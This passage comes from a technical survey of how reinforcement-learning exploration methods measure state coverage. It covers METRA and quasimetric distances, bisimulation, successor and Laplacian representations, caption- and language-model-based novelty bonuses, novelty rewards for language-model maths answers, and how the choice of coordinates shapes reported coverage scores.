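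The random dial in the earlier two-room example, which jumps to any reading at every step, gives METRA no such incentive, because its readings are all one step apart. A clock that runs by itself gives it none either. The clock shows the same time at the end of a run whatever the skill, and since the skills average to zero, its contribution to the objective also averages to zero. METRA therefore handles variation that is fast or outside the agent's control. It can't exclude variation that is slow, controllable and useless without further information, because turning a useless dial through 1,000 positions takes as many steps as turning the lock of a safe through 1,000 positions.

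Important changes can also be quick. A robot next to a vase can break it in one step, and no sequence of actions can repair it. The temporal distance from intact to broken is 1, and the distance back is infinite. METRA uses straight-line distance in the embedding, which is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the smaller of the two temporal distances. Breaking the vase therefore moves the embedding by at most 1, the same limit that applies to a single step across the floor.

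The compression affects places too. Suppose a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 to climb back up a ramp. In the embedding, the foot of the ledge must then lie within 1 of the top, and the point that can lie furthest from the top is about halfway up the ramp. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the embedding "conservative". They considered it a minor problem for their benchmarks, where the robots could mostly undo their movements.

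GEM's penalty is symmetric as well. Guo and colleagues note that it treats a one-way transition roughly like a two-way transition with half the probability. GEM still matched other exploration methods on MountainCar and a pole swing-up task, both of which have asymmetric transitions. But in those tasks the agent can return to earlier states by a longer route, so the results provide little evidence about how GEM handles breakage.

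Park and colleagues propose a quasimetric as a remedy, but leave it to later work. A quasimetric is a distance that may differ between the two directions. It must still be zero from a state to itself, never be negative, and satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the minimum number of steps from one state to another in a deterministic environment is always a quasimetric, and that no symmetric distance can reproduce it exactly when the two directions differ.

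Steccanella and colleagues give a formula for computing a distance from embeddings that can differ by direction. In one setting of the formula, the distance from x to y is the largest amount by which any component of x exceeds the same component of y, or zero if none does. Two components are enough to represent breaking a vase, which is easy to do and practically impossible to undo. If the intact vase is at (1, 0) and the broken vase is at (0, 1000), the distance from intact to broken is 1, because only the first component is larger, and the distance back is 1,000.

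Networks can learn such distances from recorded runs. If an agent was in state u and reached v seven steps later, the distance from u to v is at most seven. Steccanella and colleagues push the estimates up as far as these limits allow. Their results were more accurate than those of earlier methods in environments whose true distances they knew. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) builds the triangle inequality into the network, which helps an agent join pieces of different runs into a route that no single run followed. In *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026), the learned distance is the sum of a symmetric part and a directed part. The directed part dominated in PushT, a task of pushing a block into place, but the balance varied from task to task.

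These methods estimate distances for reaching goals, and a coverage objective that used them would still need a direction in which to measure. A broken vase is one step away from an intact one, so breaking it would hardly count if distance were measured that way. In the other direction, from broken to intact, the distance is the largest available, and an agent rewarded for distance would break the vase first. The quasimetric shows that the change is irreversible, but somebody has to decide whether that should count for or against the action.

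### Comparing states by what follows from them

Bisimulation addresses the useless dial. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves equivalent. A bisimulation metric turns this into a matter of degree:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ c_R |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T W_d(P_{s,a}, P_{t,a}) ]

Here r is the reward, P_{s,a} is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and W_d is the Wasserstein distance computed with d itself. The constant c_R weights differences in immediate reward, and c_T, which is below 1, weights later differences. Many learning methods use an on-policy version, which averages over a given policy's actions instead of taking the maximum.

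Suppose that in the earlier example of two rooms, one empty and one with a random dial, the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step in the empty room and 0 elsewhere. The eight dial readings earn the same reward and have the same future, so the distances between them are zero and the nine states reduce to two. If the reward instead depended on stopping the dial at the right number, the readings would no longer all be zero distance apart. The reward determines which details are irrelevant, so nobody has to specify them for the robot.

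A task-free agent has no reward, so the first term is zero for every pair of states. Setting d to zero everywhere then satisfies the equation, and this is the only bounded solution because c_T is below 1. All states therefore merge into one, and entropy computed after the merge is zero for every policy. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) describes the same failure for the underlying relation, which may merge all states when there is no reward.

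A similar problem arises when rewards are rare, since an agent that has not yet found any has no reason to distinguish states. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference between actual rewards with the difference between predicted ones. Its proof that distances don't collapse assumes that the predictor's errors have some variance. But where all true rewards are zero, any difference between predictions is error, so the metric separates states because the predictor is wrong about them in different ways. This may be enough to start exploration, but it isn't evidence that the states differ in any way that matters. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) adds a novelty reward and an inverse-dynamics requirement, neither of which is part of the original definition of the bisimulation metric.

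Goals can also replace rewards. If reaching a chosen state earns a reward of 1, states at different distances from it no longer have the same future. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) builds skills on a goal-based version of bisimulation. In a sample maze, it reports that HILP, a method based on global temporal distances, distorted the maze's structure, in contrast to its own representation. Distances in goal-based bisimulation depend on the set of goals, so the designer has to choose the goals or a rule for generating them.

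Inverse dynamics needs neither rewards nor goals. As described earlier, an encoder trained to predict the action between two consecutive observations could succeed using only a cell's number modulo 3, which merges a 99-cell corridor into three groups. The method in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* instead predicts the whole sequence of actions that led to an observation, so the number modulo 3 is no longer enough. A robot that is five cells to the right of its start after five steps must have moved right every time. Modulo 3, its position is the same as two cells to the right, which it could have reached by many other sequences. The method therefore has to distinguish more cells to identify the sequence.

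The method uses these predictions to explore. If it can't tell two action sequences apart by the observations they lead to, it treats them as reaching the same state and drops one. It then extends the remaining sequences by one action to collect data for the next time step. The agent is therefore covering a list of states that it has built from its own influence on the environment. The list leaves out background traffic and random dials because they carry no information about the agent's actions, but it includes all 1,000 positions of the dial that the robot turns by hand.

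### Distances that change with the policy

A successor representation describes each state s under a policy π by the expected discounted number of future visits to every state. Two states are close if these numbers are similar. On the four-cell floor, if each step has half the weight of the one before, the cycler, which always moves clockwise, has predicted visits from A and B that overlap by 53%, and from A and C by 40%. For a robot that always waits where it is, the predicted visits from different cells don't overlap, so every cell is as far as possible from every other. The temporal distances from A to B and from A to C are 1 and 2 steps in both cases, because they depend on what the robot could do.

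*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, 2023) uses the representation to predict entropy rather than to measure distance. The agent keeps a record of the states it has visited in the current run. For each possible action, it adds the visits it expects to make afterwards to this record, then picks the action whose combined visits have the highest entropy. Because the policy depends on the record, a single run can cover a 4 × 4 grid without repeating a cell, whereas the mixture of Hazan and colleagues needs many runs. The expected visits depend on the agent's current policy, so they change as it learns.

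The graph Laplacian is also built from a policy. States are points joined by links, and each link is weighted by how readily the policy moves between the two states. The Laplacian is the matrix D − W, where W contains the weights and the diagonal matrix D contains their sum for each state. Apart from a constant one, its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues change little between well-connected states and sharply where connections are weak, so they can serve as coordinates.

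Consider four cells in a row, with A and B in one room, C and D in the next, and a door between B and C. If the policy crosses the door as readily as it moves within a room, the door accounts for 41% of the difference between A and D in the slowest non-constant eigenvector. If it crosses a tenth as readily, the door accounts for 90%. In temporal distance, the door is one step out of three, or 33%, in both cases. The eigenvector therefore places the second room far away when the agent seldom visits it, which gives the agent a reason to go there, and brings it closer as visits become frequent. This can help exploration, but the same set of visits can get a different score later in training.

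Steccanella and colleagues object that successor distances reflect one particular policy and are hard to interpret, while Laplacian distances are symmetric and so can't represent irreversible changes. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, point out that the slowest feature in an agent's experience may be a countdown timer or passing traffic. An agent using an option (a skill that lasts for several steps) trained to change that feature would earn reward without doing anything. Their agent, Wayfarer, therefore also trains the encoder for its Laplacian features to predict the first action taken between two observations several steps apart, so that the features tend to follow what the agent controls.

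Wayfarer learns two skills for each feature, one that increases it and one that decreases it. In the game Private Eye, a single skill learned to travel through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. After 6% of training, it could already reach a key item that takes about 600 correct button presses in sequence. Across ten hard Atari games, agents with the skills had a median score 2.5 times that of agents without them, but a mean score only 1.2 times as high. Restricting the Laplacian to controllable features also improved overall performance. These agents learned from the game's score as well, so the results show that the distances help agents find rewards, but the results don't directly measure coverage.

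### What later methods add to METRA

METRA rewards the distance between the start and end of a run, which doesn't require the agent to visit the states in between. *TLDR* (Bae, Park and Lee, 2024) combines temporal distance with the nearest-neighbour rewards used for entropy. It trains an embedding whose distances approximate the number of steps between states, then rewards the agent for reaching states whose nearest neighbours in that embedding are far away. In large simulated mazes, the four-legged Ant reached much more of the floor with TLDR than with METRA, under which it tended to return to the furthest places it had already reached. METRA did better with HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that can move only forwards and backwards.

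TLDR's reward is the logarithm of one plus the average neighbour distance. As an earlier example showed, changing the units of distance can change how a reward of this form ranks policies. TLDR measures distance in time steps, so halving the time step doubles every distance and can change which behaviour scores higher. TLDR also learned more slowly than METRA on a simulated quadruped with image input, which Bae and colleagues attribute mainly to the difficulty of learning to reach goals from pixels. Images can be harder to learn from than body readings even when the distance between states is the same for both.

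GenDa, the 2026 method that separates position from the policy's input, also addresses a problem in METRA, where stored runs stop matching the skill vectors that produced them as the encoder changes. GenDa relabels each stored run with the direction in which it moves through the current embedding. It reached higher coverage than METRA in all the tested environments and learned to move a simulated dog and fish when the other methods failed. GenDa keeps METRA's one-step limit, so these changes don't affect which states count as far apart.

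Another successor, *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025), distinguishes skills by the period at which they repeat. METRA alone can't reward these skills because repeated movements cancel out. When the two methods are combined, METRA sets the agent's direction of travel and the new method sets the rhythm of its movements. The periods also come from temporal distances, so they don't depend on the coordinates.

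In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) have the user split the state into parts in advance and choose an objective for each. They found that METRA worked well for a four-legged robot's position on the floor, which can keep changing in one direction, but less well for its orientation, because a robot that keeps turning returns to its starting orientation. They therefore used DIAYN, the mutual-information method, for orientation. They also added rewards for a stable posture and penalties for violent movements. The resulting skills, which included walking while pitching and ducking while rotating, worked on a real robot without further training.

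Rho and colleagues tried METRA on a simulated humanoid with 69 controllable joint movements. Its arms, legs, torso and head moved independently, and it learned no recognisable skill. They attribute this to the number of possible movements growing exponentially with the number of joints, while useful movements remain a small part of them. Their own method starts from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. It trains an encoder to give each recording its own direction in the embedding, then has the agent imitate the recordings and explore the directions between them. The humanoid learned all five kinds of movement and new variations on them, such as different ways of running and punching.

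## Do language and pretrained models separate states in better places?

Rho and colleagues gave their humanoid recordings of the movements people make. Captions are a larger record of human behavior, and they show which differences people mention. In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) proposed rewarding agents for novelty in embeddings trained on captioned photographs. They argue that people use similar words for situations that look different but work alike, use different words where causes differ, and leave out irrelevant detail. A person would describe a noisy television as "a TV with no signal" whatever the pattern on its screen, so an agent looking for new descriptions would soon move on.

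### A bonus that the policy never sees

In these agents, the embedding affects only the reward. A separate component, used only during training, embeds each observation and gives the agent a bonus if the embedding is unlike earlier ones. The policy receives only the camera image and an instruction, and its network learns to process images from scratch. Any advantage must therefore come from where the agent went during training, not from better image processing in the policy.

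Tam and colleagues tested two existing bonuses. Never Give Up stores the embeddings from the current run and rewards distance from the nearest ones, much like nearest-neighbour entropy estimates. Random network distillation, or RND, trains one network to imitate a fixed one. Its bonus is the imitation error, which shrinks for observations the agent has met often. Both bonuses depend on which observations the encoder treats as alike, although neither is an entropy.

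The experiments with Never Give Up compared several encoders. The standard encoder learns by inverse dynamics alongside the policy, while the language-based encoders were fixed. CLIP and ALM each combine an image encoder with a text encoder, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. BERT processes only text. The text encoders used captions that a program wrote from the simulator's internal data, while the image encoders needed no captions during exploration. One agent used ImageNet features, which are learned without captions, as a control.

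The most direct test of exploration was in City, a simulated town 270 metres on each side with a new layout in every run. The agent had no task, and its coverage was the number of map grid squares it entered in each run of 11,250 steps.

| What the novelty bonus compares | Squares entered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 83 |
| ImageNet features | 111 |
| Caption-trained image features, CLIP | 153 |
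| Caption-trained image features, ALM | 162 |
| Simulator captions, CLIP text encoder | 225 |
| Simulator captions, ALM text encoder | 241 |
| The agent's coordinates | 346 |
| The grid square the agent is in | 539 |

Caption-trained image features roughly doubled the area visited, compared with inverse dynamics. ImageNet features produced about a third of that increase, so not all of it required captions. The simulator's captions nearly tripled the area, even though they describe the building or object in view and many places in the town share a description. An agent rewarded for seeing new kinds of things has to keep moving, and so covers more of the map. An agent that receives its coordinates covers much more. On this test, language is therefore a weaker substitute for coordinates, useful when a designer doesn't have them or doesn't know that location matters.

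The second environment, Playroom, is a simulated house with furniture and toys, where the agents received a task reward as well as the bonus. The language-based encoders improved Never Give Up's sample efficiency by 50–70% on lifting an object and putting one on a bed or tray, and by 18–38% on finding a teddy bear or rubber duck somewhere in the house. ImageNet features helped with lifting and putting but slowed the search. Tam and colleagues suggest that features trained to name a single object are suited to tasks about single objects but not to rooms that contain many.

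Seo and colleagues attributed the success of random encoders to their stability, so the language encoders might have done better only because they were fixed. To test this, Tam and colleagues gave a new agent a fixed inverse-dynamics encoder from a fully trained agent. The new agent learned no faster than the standard version. The content of the language embeddings therefore mattered, but the results also depended on the settings. The pretrained embeddings worked well only when the agent stored one every eighth step, and the researchers tuned the size of the Playroom bonus separately for each encoder.

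### Merging states at all, or merging them by meaning?

Captions group many images under one description, and any such grouping might help by giving the agent fewer things to explore. Tam and colleagues tested this with shuffled captions. In the unshuffled version, a network learned to caption what the agent saw, and the agent earned a bonus when the network predicted the simulator's caption badly. In the shuffled version, a fixed random network turned each image into a number. The researchers divided the number line into intervals, assigned one caption to each, and chose the widths so that every caption came up as often as it had for an agent trained with true captions. Images now shared a caption because of random visual features.

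Agents with true captions did better. Agents with shuffled captions still learned to lift objects faster than agents with ordinary image-based RND, but they failed at putting and finding. Merging states alone therefore helped only with lifting, the easiest task.

Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) seem to have found the opposite in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*. They tested agents in the MiniGrid mazes and in MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games. In both, short messages accompany events such as opening a door. Across 13 tasks, adding the messages to two exploration methods improved performance by 47% and 85%. The agents still performed competitively when the researchers replaced each message with an arbitrary identifier, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2.

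The control with arbitrary identifiers preserves which states share a message and hides only how the messages relate to one another, whereas shuffling changes which states share a message. Suppose a room has a door that can be open or closed and a lamp that can be bright or dim. If the captions mention only the door, a robot gets 1 bit of entropy by keeping it open half the time. Replacing "open door" and "closed door" with 1 and 2 changes nothing, because Shannon entropy does not depend on labels. But the lamp changes more of the image than the door does, so a grouping by visual features may separate bright images from dim ones. The robot could then get the full bit without touching the door, by keeping the lamp bright half the time.

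The findings are compatible because most of the benefit came from dividing states in ways that suited the tasks, and an agent can use those divisions without knowing what the words mean.

The meaning of the words did help one of the two methods that Mu and colleagues tested. In L-AMIGo, a teacher network proposes messages as goals for the agent, and using real words instead of identifiers improved performance by 32%. A network that has learned when "go to the red door" is a suitable goal can apply this to "go to the yellow door". L-NovelD gives a bonus for messages that are new in the current run, and using real words made no significant difference.

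Relations between messages matter more when the bonus measures distance. If messages are represented by identifiers, two messages about doors and one about a ball all differ equally. In an embedding, the two door messages should be closer to each other than to the ball message, so a distance-based bonus favours the ball message.

Relations also matter when the wording varies. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that L-AMIGo, which requires an exact match, cannot handle a game with many phrasings of the same goal, such as "go to the door" and "approach the door". An embedding can place the two close together. Mu and colleagues' test environments mostly used fixed templates, which gave identifiers an advantage they would not have with free-form text.

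In both studies, the boundaries came partly from programmers. Playroom's captions mention whether the agent is holding an object, and two of its three tasks are about picking things up. MiniGrid's messages report completed actions such as opening doors and picking up keys, which its tasks require. The results with these captions and messages show that well-placed boundaries help, but are weak evidence that ordinary language puts boundaries in the right places. The caption-trained image encoders are better evidence, because they helped about as much in Playroom as the simulator's own captions even though nobody had adapted them to it.

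L-NovelD performed worse with the message bonus alone. Mu and colleagues kept its original bonus for new states because messages can be too rare to guide an agent that has not found any yet. A fixed reward for every message also failed, because MiniGrid has 652 possible messages and each task needs only 6 to 12 of them on average.

### Using a model's judgement and predictions

Later methods use pretrained models for more than measuring distance. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to pick the more interesting image from pairs collected during an agent's early exploration. They then trained a smaller network on the answers to score individual images. The agent seeks high scores and, once it reaches an interesting situation, gives more weight to actions whose results its own predictive models disagree about.

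This method's score is similar to the target distribution in state marginal matching, except that GPT-4 rather than the designer determines which states should get more visits. The score does not determine which states count as the same, because it is a single number and two very different scenes can share it. The novelty comes from the disagreement term, which the agent computes in its own learned representation.

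Sancaktar and colleagues counted how often the agent interacted with objects in Robodesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk. SENSEI interacted with most objects more often than two methods that didn't use GPT-4's judgement. One, which used only disagreement, mostly stretched the arm. The other, which used RND, mostly moved the arm around the centre of the image, where it hit buttons. They ran each method three times. A version of SENSEI in which GPT-4 also wrote the description of the environment did roughly as well, so the method didn't depend on a human expert's hints.

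Rewarding interest without novelty worked poorly. In a MiniHack task where the agent must fetch a key and open a chest, an agent trained only on GPT-4's interest score often carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside it, because standing there with the key scored highly and opening the chest would have ended the run.

In *What You Think Is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) use language for prediction instead. Their method, GLANCE, trains an agent built on a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images. Before each action, the agent writes down what it expects to happen. A small network converts the model's internal state at the end of that prediction into image features. The agent then earns a bonus equal to the squared distance between these features and those of the next image. GLANCE therefore rewards the agent for reaching events that its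 verbal reasoning fails to predict, as measured in the features of its own image encoder.

Across five tasks, including box-pushing puzzles, indoor navigation and robot manipulation, GLANCE raised the average score from 0.81 to 0.86 when the agent also received frequent feedback, and from 0.76 to 0.80 when feedback was sparse. The researchers measured task performance, not coverage, so these results support the bonus as a training aid but don't show that the agent reached a wider range of states.

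The bonus is also an unstable measure of coverage. The projector learns quickly, so the prediction error shrinks while there is still much to explore. Li, Hou and colleagues therefore reset the projector to random values whenever the error stops changing, which makes the error jump and familiar states earn a bonus again. They cause such changes on purpose, whereas earlier researchers tried to prevent changes in the encoder from making old views look new. They report that success rates rose after the resets.

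### New scenes without new solutions

Robot policies increasingly include a vision-language model. *Venture* (Yardımcı, November 2026) uses that model to measure novelty by applying RND to the model's output combined with the robot's state. It adds the result to the reward for completing a task.

Yardımcı first tested whether this measure distinguishes unfamiliar situations from familiar ones. Each comparison paired an episode of a task the robot had never completed with an episode of a familiar task. A predictor trained on tasks the robot could already do gave the unfamiliar task the higher novelty score in 82–84% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Scores based on the part of the policy that produces movements did no better than chance within a pool of 90 tasks. Scores based on the vision-language output of a different robot policy reached 95–97% within the same pool.

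However, the vision-language model processes the instruction as well as the camera images, so an episode with an unfamiliar instruction could count as novel before the robot has moved. The test shows that the measure can distinguish tasks, but not that it detects the physical outcomes a robot must discover to complete them.

The reward has not yet helped with unsolved tasks. In a first pair of training runs, the robot initially had no success on 65 tasks. It then succeeded in 3 of 1,156 episodes of those tasks with the novelty reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. On ten tasks left out of training, the robot initially solved 74 episodes in 100. It solved 75 after training with the reward and 66 after training without it, but this difference could be chance. These results are preliminary because each condition had only one run. Yardımcı suggests that in a failure of this kind, the reward may be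 too weak to change where the robot goes, or reaching new states may not be enough to solve new tasks.

Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, vary the instruction instead of rewarding novelty. When they told a simulated robot to close the microwave, it picked up a mug, apparently repeating a similar task from its training. A vision-language model reviewed the failed attempts and suggested other wordings. The same robot succeeded, without further training, when told to push on the microwave door until it shuts. The researchers then trained the policy on such successes so that it would also work with the original instruction.

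This method explores the set of instructions, where two instructions differ usefully if they lead to different behaviour. On three real-world tasks, the average success rate tripled in less than an hour. An RND bonus did less well in the same study. Yardımcı reports that it achieved 55.5% success on a set of simulated tasks, against 58.4% for ordinary random variation of the actions. On the hard tasks in that set, the rates were 10.5% and 13.3%. A robot can reach many new arrangements of a kitchen without closing the microwave, while an instruction that names the door directs it towards the relevant change.

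### Different answers to the same question

When a language model learns to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning, the space to cover is the set of possible answers. Standard training often makes the model repeat its most common line of reasoning, which improves its first attempt but can reduce the chance that at least one of many attempts is right.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure the difference between answers in the model's own internal representation. They average the last layer's activations over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, which gives a vector h. If earlier answers have vectors h₁, h₂ and so on, the novelty of a new one is

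novelty(h) = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The matrix Σ measures how strongly earlier answers cover each direction, so its inverse gives lower novelty to answers in directions that already have many. If λ = 1 and three earlier answers all have the vector (1, 0), another answer at (1, 0) has a novelty of 1/4, while one at (0, 1) has a novelty of 1.

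This measure partly avoids one weakness of nearest-neighbour distances, which change when an output of the encoder is stretched. If λ were zero and the earlier answers covered every direction, multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix A would leave the novelty unchanged, because h becomes Ah, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the factors cancel. In practice, the vectors have 512 dimensions and there are often fewer earlier answers than that, so some directions are not covered. In those directions, the novelty is the squared length of h divided by λ, which still depends on the scale of the vectors.

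Tuyls and colleagues first used the measure to pick varied answers from a large pool and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this number improved by more than 50% over random picking on four sets of maths and coding problems. Averaging the representations of all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the last token's. Weak models gained nothing or got worse, presumably because their representations separate answers in less useful places. The method also didn't help when the pool was sampled very randomly, and the researchers suspect that incoherent text looked novel without being correct.

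They then added the measure to the reward during training. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 80 attempts by the resulting model were as likely to include a correct answer as 256 attempts by a model with standard training. The resulting model's answers were also less probable under the original model, which suggests that training did more than reinforce answers the original model was already likely to give.

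The representation can also come from a model trained on data other than human language. In a test with protein sequences, Tuyls and colleagues used embeddings from a model trained on proteins. They had to check an average of 6.7 sequences before finding one that passed a computer test of plausibility, compared with 240.3 when picking at random.

*ExTra*, by Hu, Jia and colleagues (June 2026), rewards novelty only when an answer is correct. A small, separate language model embeds each answer, and a correct answer's bonus is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between its embedding and those of other answers to the same problem. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a correct answer whose closest match has a similarity of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1.

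Under this condition, the agent no longer earns a reward for incoherent text, and it spreads its answers only among correct ones. But the condition requires a way to check answers, so the agent is no longer exploring without a task.

ExTra raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average single-attempt accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 47.1% to 52.0%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 73.2%. ExTra combines a novelty bonus with restarting failed attempts from promising intermediate steps. The bonus alone achieved 51.1% and 70.6%, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

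Hu and colleagues also compared ways of deciding which answers count as different, as a counterpart to the caption studies. Merging free-form text by meaning did better than merging it by exact wording. The model solved 73.2% of problems within 16 attempts when they measured novelty with embeddings, and 68.2% when they measured it by new four-word sequences. For a single attempt, the difference was only one percentage point. Measuring novelty by four-word sequences rewards a paraphrase of an old solution, whereas a sentence embedding should place the paraphrase near the original.

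ExTra's direct evidence for greater variety is weaker. Its answers were the most diverse by an embedding-based score, but the embeddings came from the same family of models as the reward. Its answers also had less word overlap with each other than those of the other methods, which is more independent evidence. However, a competing method had a slightly higher share of distinct four-word sequences, at 0.59 against 0.58. The improvement over 16 attempts shows that the model solved more problems, but not that it found more ways to solve each one.

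### What captions leave out

An embedding trained on captions reflects what people choose to mention in them, which is usually objects and seldom exact positions, forces or temperatures. This can help a household robot, whose later tasks will probably involve the things people talk about. Tam and colleagues suggest adapting the training data when the tasks need different distinctions. This is practical, but it again requires somebody to know those distinctions in advance.

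Physical detail is a known weakness of CLIP. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. With both encoders fixed, agents using CLIP did much worse on unfamiliar images. CLIP was also worse at separating the objects in an image. The two encoders performed similarly after further training on the agent's own images. The experiment does not measure the effect on a novelty bonus, because these agents used the encoders to choose actions. However, a bonus cannot reward a difference that its encoder fails to represent.

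Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, tested how well language-based scores follow a robot's progress towards a goal. The tasks ranged from opening a cabinet drawer, which visibly changes the scene, to inserting a peg, which hardly changes it. A score that compared images directly with the goal through CLIP rose in only 72% of the steps from one stage of a task to the next. With the best method that first wrote captions, the score rose in 67%.

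More detailed captions can recover some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues asked their captioning model to include object positions and the state of the gripper, not just "robot arm near cup". But extra detail also splits states the designer may have wanted to merge, such as different postures of the arm. Another remedy is to combine several kinds of novelty, as L-NovelD does with messages and states. The designer must then decide how much to weight each one.

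Unfamiliar images cause a further problem. Tam and colleagues expected their encoders to work best in photorealistic environments and less well in games such as those on Atari. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, showed GPT-4o seven Atari games. It recognised the road to cross in one and the enemy ships in two others, but in another it failed to identify the small pink square that represented the player. An encoder that also missed the square would give the agent little reward for moving it. Newer models may not make this mistake, but they still can't identify an object that is out of view. Sancaktar and colleagues had to give GPT-4 a second camera angle because the robot arm's surroundings were partly hidden.

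A change that the caption omits can still affect the objective. Suppose cells C and D of the four-cell floor lie behind a door, and the caption reads "a closed door" whether or not the door is locked. If a robot permanently locks itself out, the caption stays the same, so the act itself doesn't affect its score. But the robot can no longer visit C or D. If the four cells have different captions, this lowers the highest entropy it can reach, and a robot trained on whole runs can learn to leave the lock alone.

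The objective misses the change if none of its effects alter a caption before the run ends. Suppose a robot can overtighten a bolt and start a crack inside a gas tank. The tank looks the same and gets the same caption until it bursts a year later. If the run ends before then, a policy that cracks every tank scores the same as one that cracks none. Longer runs help little if the objective discounts later steps. The agent also has no reason to visit both the cracked and intact states, so its records may contain no cracked tanks, and then nobody could use them to train a robot to find one.

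## How much do coverage results depend on the coordinates in which they are reported?

Researchers often train an agent with one description of the states and score it with another. In their simulated town, Tam and colleagues computed the novelty bonus by comparing captions or image features, but scored the agent by the number of map squares it entered. The description used for scoring usually consists of one to three coordinates that a researcher picked by hand. Changing these coordinates can reverse a comparison between agents even if every agent behaves exactly as before.

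Tam and colleagues acknowledge that maximising their score requires only knowing the agent's location, not understanding the scene. They report the other agents' scores as fractions of the score achieved by an agent rewarded on its own coordinates.

### What METRA's scores count

Park and colleagues tested METRA, their skill-discovery method based on temporal distance, in four simulated environments where a robot learns to move about and a fifth, Kitchen, with a robot arm. The state of the four-legged Ant has 29 dimensions, including its position, orientation, joint angles and velocities, but the coverage score uses only the two that give its position on the floor. The researchers divide the floor into squares one unit wide and count the squares that any of the evaluated runs enters. HalfCheetah has an 18-dimensional state and moves along a line, so they count intervals of length 1. In Kitchen,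 they count how many of six predefined tasks the arm happens to complete. The tasks involve a kettle, a microwave, a light switch, two cabinets and a burner.

An Ant that tried many joint angles while staying in one square would score 1. It has eight joints, so even with only three positions per joint it could adopt 3⁸ = 6,561 postures without adding a square. When Park and colleagues gave METRA a discrete set of skills, it learned a backflip and a static posture as well as ways of travelling. The static posture also adds nothing to the floor count, and the backflip adds to it only through the distance it happens to cover.

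The paper's introduction says that pure exploration methods "fail to cover the state space" of the 29-dimensional Ant. The results section adds the qualifier "in terms of x-y coordinates", which is what the researchers measured. They attribute the failure to the practically endless combinations of joint angles and positions, which let an agent keep finding new postures while staying in nearly the same place. If they are right, some of the agents trained with other methods may have covered more postures than METRA did, and counting the x-y positions they visited could not have shown it.

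The score also suits METRA, because the researchers measured coverage in the same two dimensions that its embedding for the Ant had learned to represent. METRA deserves credit for finding those dimensions by itself. Some earlier work, including some on the mutual-information method DIAYN, supplied an "x-y prior", which tells the method in advance that floor position is what matters. Park and colleagues list this prior among the aids they did not use.

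Counting floor squares still makes sense, because many things people want from a mobile robot begin with getting somewhere. A count over all 29 dimensions would also be useless in practice. The main score for skills comes from 48 runs, each 200 steps long for the Ant, and on a fine grid nearly all of those 9,600 visits would fall in different cells for any agent that kept moving.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the skills were useful by freezing each method's skills and training a second controller to choose among them every 25 or 50 steps. METRA was the best or close to the best on all five tasks. But in four of those tasks the robot has to reach points on the floor or along a line, and in the fifth HalfCheetah has to jump hurdles as it runs. The results therefore confirm that skills which cover the floor are good for travelling, but provide little evidence about other uses.

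Kitchen is a more independent test because its tasks depend on objects. METRA did best there too when agents had to reproduce goal images. But the exploration methods did much less badly in Kitchen. Most methods completed all six tasks at some point during training, so the researchers switched to stricter counts to tell them apart.

### A runner and a gymnast

Suppose two robots have identical bodies. One, the runner, covers 80 floor cells with a single gait that takes it through the same ten postures in every cell. The other, the gymnast, stays in one spot and moves two joints through every combination of 25 angles for one and 40 for the other, for a total of 1,000 postures. Each robot divides its time evenly among the cells it enters, so ranking the two by entropy gives the same order as counting those cells.

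| What we count | Runner | Gymnast |
|---|---|---|
| Floor cells | 80 | 1 |
| Posture cells | 10 | 1,000 |
| Combinations of floor and posture | 800 | 1,000 |
| Combinations, with floor cells half as wide | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Combinations, with posture cells half as wide | 1,600 | 4,000 |

The runner covers more floor cells, and the gymnast covers more posture cells. Counting combinations of floor and posture cells takes both into account, but the result depends on the cell sizes. Halving the width of the floor cells quadruples the number the runner covers, while the gymnast still stands in one. Halving the width of the posture cells instead quadruples the gymnast's count, because the gymnast varies two angles independently. It only doubles the runner's count, because the runner's gait is a single loop through the possible postures.

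A courier company would choose the runner, but someone who needs a robot to work in the cramped space under a sink might prefer the gymnast. If a paper reported only the first row of the table, the second customer would have no reason to consider the gymnast.

### Cells, borders and pooled runs

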